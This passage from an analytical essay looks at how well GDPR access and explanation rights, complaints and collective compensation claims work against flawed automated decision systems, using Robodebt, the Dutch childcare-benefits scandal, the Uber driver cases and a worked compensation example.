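These requests all relate to noyb's own cases, and a campaign group tends to pursue companies it suspects of breaking the law. The share of satisfactory answers across all companies is therefore probably higher. On the other hand, unlike most people, noyb has lawyers who can send reminders.

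Researchers have tested requests for explanations less often. In *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), customers recruited by Dexe, Franke and colleagues asked 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set premiums. The answers had gaps, some of which may stem from differences between the language versions of the GDPR. An insurer could argue that setting a premium is not the kind of automated decision it has to explain, so a poor answer was not necessarily unlawful.

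A single reply to an access request is hard to judge because the person doesn't know what is missing. Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten (2018), in *Collectively exercising the right of access*, worked with volunteers who sent more than a hundred requests and shared the replies. They found widespread non-compliance, and that comparing replies to similar requests made it easier to tell which organisations had left something out. Such a comparison could help the first applicant if another customer's letter mentioned payment history and hers did not.

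Many people never ask for human intervention or for their data. Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they had a right to human intervention, according to a survey that PPC Land cites. Workers who know their rights may still be afraid to use them. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research's *Recovering workers’ data to negotiate and monitor collective agreements* describes a project on delivery and ride-hailing platforms in five countries, in which many workers avoided access requests for fear of retaliation. Others recovered their data and used it to challenge deactivations successfully. Companies can also make it difficult to submit a request. In its decision on Uber, the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), found that drivers had to go through too many unclear steps in the app to reach the request form.

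Experts from ten EU countries concluded that employers' data-protection duties are widely underenforced (Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*). The Commission's proposed limits on access requests could make this worse. In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined how four workplace cases would have turned out under the Commission's amendments. All four, including those against Uber and Ola, had ended in enforcement or a successful claim (described in Turki 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

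They concluded that the companies could have resisted more of the drivers' requests, for example by arguing that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers might have had to make narrower requests, challenge refusals or hire a lawyer just to see their data. Uber could also have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though a person could have made the decisions.

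Workers or regulators had won all four cases, so the study cannot show how often access requests succeed. It also tests the Commission's text, and the member states have since dropped the change to Article 22 from their drafts. Its point about evidence is still strong, because a worker who cannot get the employer's records may be right that a system is faulty but unable to prove it.

By contrast, the German employers' confederation, the BDA, complains in its *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026) that employees use access requests as leverage and often offer to drop them in exchange for compensation. But a writer on Verfassungsblog (2025) argues that a company cannot know anyone's true motive, and that people could say their purpose was data protection. The Court of Justice has since held that even a first request can be abusive. Reed Smith's *Access denied* advises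 companies that they need documented facts about the particular request before refusing it. An employee's written offer to drop a request in exchange for money might provide such facts, but Uber would have had trouble finding them in the drivers' questions about their own dismissals.

### Robodebt

In 2016 the Australian government began using software on a large scale to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only an annual total. The software divided that total evenly and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each fortnight.

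For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefit. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, including the 13 in which she had no work. For simplicity, this example assumes that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above A$100.

| In each of the 13 fortnights without work | True figures | After averaging |
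|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The software would calculate that she owed 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, when she owed nothing. The figure for her yearly income was correct, so checking the input data would not have revealed the problem. The government expected people to disprove such debts with payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier.

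A clear explanation in the first letter, in 2016, could have helped her. If she had seen A$1,000 listed for a fortnight when she had no job, she would have spotted the mistake at once. But the early letters did not explain the averaging clearly. Even a clear letter would have helped only people who still had their records and felt able to argue, and it would not have changed the software.

Complaints exposed the flaw fairly quickly. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and similar rulings followed. The tribunal did not publish them, and the government neither appealed them nor applied them to everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government withdrew it, which left her with little to litigate. In the next test case, brought by Deanna Amato, the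 government accepted in court on 27 November 2019 that her debt had no lawful basis. It had stopped relying on averaging alone about a week earlier. Individual complaints therefore helped to end the scheme, but only two years and eight months after Carney's ruling.

By then the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to repay what it had collected, and a class action settlement that a court approved in 2021 added A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after a royal commission uncovered more about what officials knew.

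Having to justify the scheme in advance should have stopped it. The royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Officials went ahead without changing the law. A duty only to write a justification might not have stopped them, because they could have left out the legal advice. An independent reviewer with the power to demand that advice would have had a much better chance of stopping them.

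### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration checks later whether they were entitled to it. For years it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters. A missing document or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to demand the whole year's benefit back, which for some families meant tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

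From 2013 the administration used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and officials examined the applications that scored highest. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials were not told why the model had selected a particular file. The model was only one cause of the scandal. The administration also investigated entire groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, and officials and judges read the law as requiring full repayment.

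In December 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully keeping records of dual nationality and for using nationality to assess risk and look for organised fraud. In April 2022 the authority fined it another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which listed about 270,000 people and was not limited to childcare benefits. Compensation has cost far more than the fines. Each parent whom the government recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000, so the minimum payments alone exceed €1.2 billion.

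An honest explanation of the risk score could have alerted a parent to discrimination as early as 2013. But parents had little chance of getting one, and some who later asked for their files received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out. The GDPR's right to an explanation might not have helped either, because officials reviewed the files the model selected. On the Amsterdam court's reading, the right would apply only if that review was a formality.

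Complaints exposed the harsh treatment in August 2017, when the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families and urged the administration to compensate them. Parents had an individual right to contest decisions in court, but most still could not win while the judges accepted the rule behind those decisions. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, supported full repayment until it changed its interpretation in October 2019.

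Prior justification would probably have caught the use of nationality before the model went into service, which would have prevented some of the discrimination. The administration would have had to explain why being foreign was an acceptable sign of risk, and the regulator later found that it had not needed this information. Prior justification would probably have missed the demands that many families repay everything over a minor mistake, because those demands followed from a reading of benefits law and not from an inference about anybody.

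### Small awards and large groups

Compensation under Article 82 could give companies a financial reason to fix their systems. In the leading case, *Österreichische Post* (2023), Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to infer people's political preferences from social and demographic data. It linked one man to a party he did not support. He felt insulted and claimed €1,000, although the company had not shared the estimate with anyone.

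The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to compensation for a GDPR infringement only if it caused them damage, but national courts may not require that damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. The Court later added that an award should compensate for the damage and not punish the company, and that an apology may sometimes be enough. Fear that someone will misuse personal data can count as damage if, as Reed Smith puts it, the fear is well founded.

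Awards are usually small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for people who had lost control of their data when outsiders copied it from Facebook. In January 2025 it left in place an award of €500 to a woman whose phone company had reported a disputed debt to the credit bureau SCHUFA. The first applicant is in a similar position and could also claim the €300 in extra interest she paid elsewhere.

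Suppose the invented lender refuses 10,000 people in a year, sends each of them the same false reason, and would need €50,000 to test its letters properly. If 50 people sue and each receives €100, the lender pays €5,000 plus legal costs, and it may decide testing is not worthwhile. If all 10,000 receive €100, it pays €1 million. A collective action can therefore make testing worthwhile for the lender even when each award is small.

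Since June 2023 an EU directive has required member states to let approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR. In the Netherlands a collective claim can cover affected residents unless they opt out. In many other countries people have to opt in, so most of the 10,000 would probably not take part. The United Kingdom is less favourable to collective claims. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users under the older Data Protection Act, because the users could not receive damages without proof of what each had suffered.

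Having to prove damage is also an obstacle in the EU. The lender's 10,000 letters may be identical, but some recipients will have ignored them while others paid more for a loan elsewhere. A court can more easily handle a shared loss, such as the money the Australian government took from hundreds of thousands of people through Robodebt. Lawyers announced the class action over Robodebt two months before the government stopped averaging incomes, so it may have added to the pressure to stop, but it more clearly affected how much the government paid afterwards.

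The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the French drivers obtain information from Uber, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers. The drivers may benefit from the Dutch regulator's findings if these survive Uber's appeal, but some of the deactivations date back to 2018.
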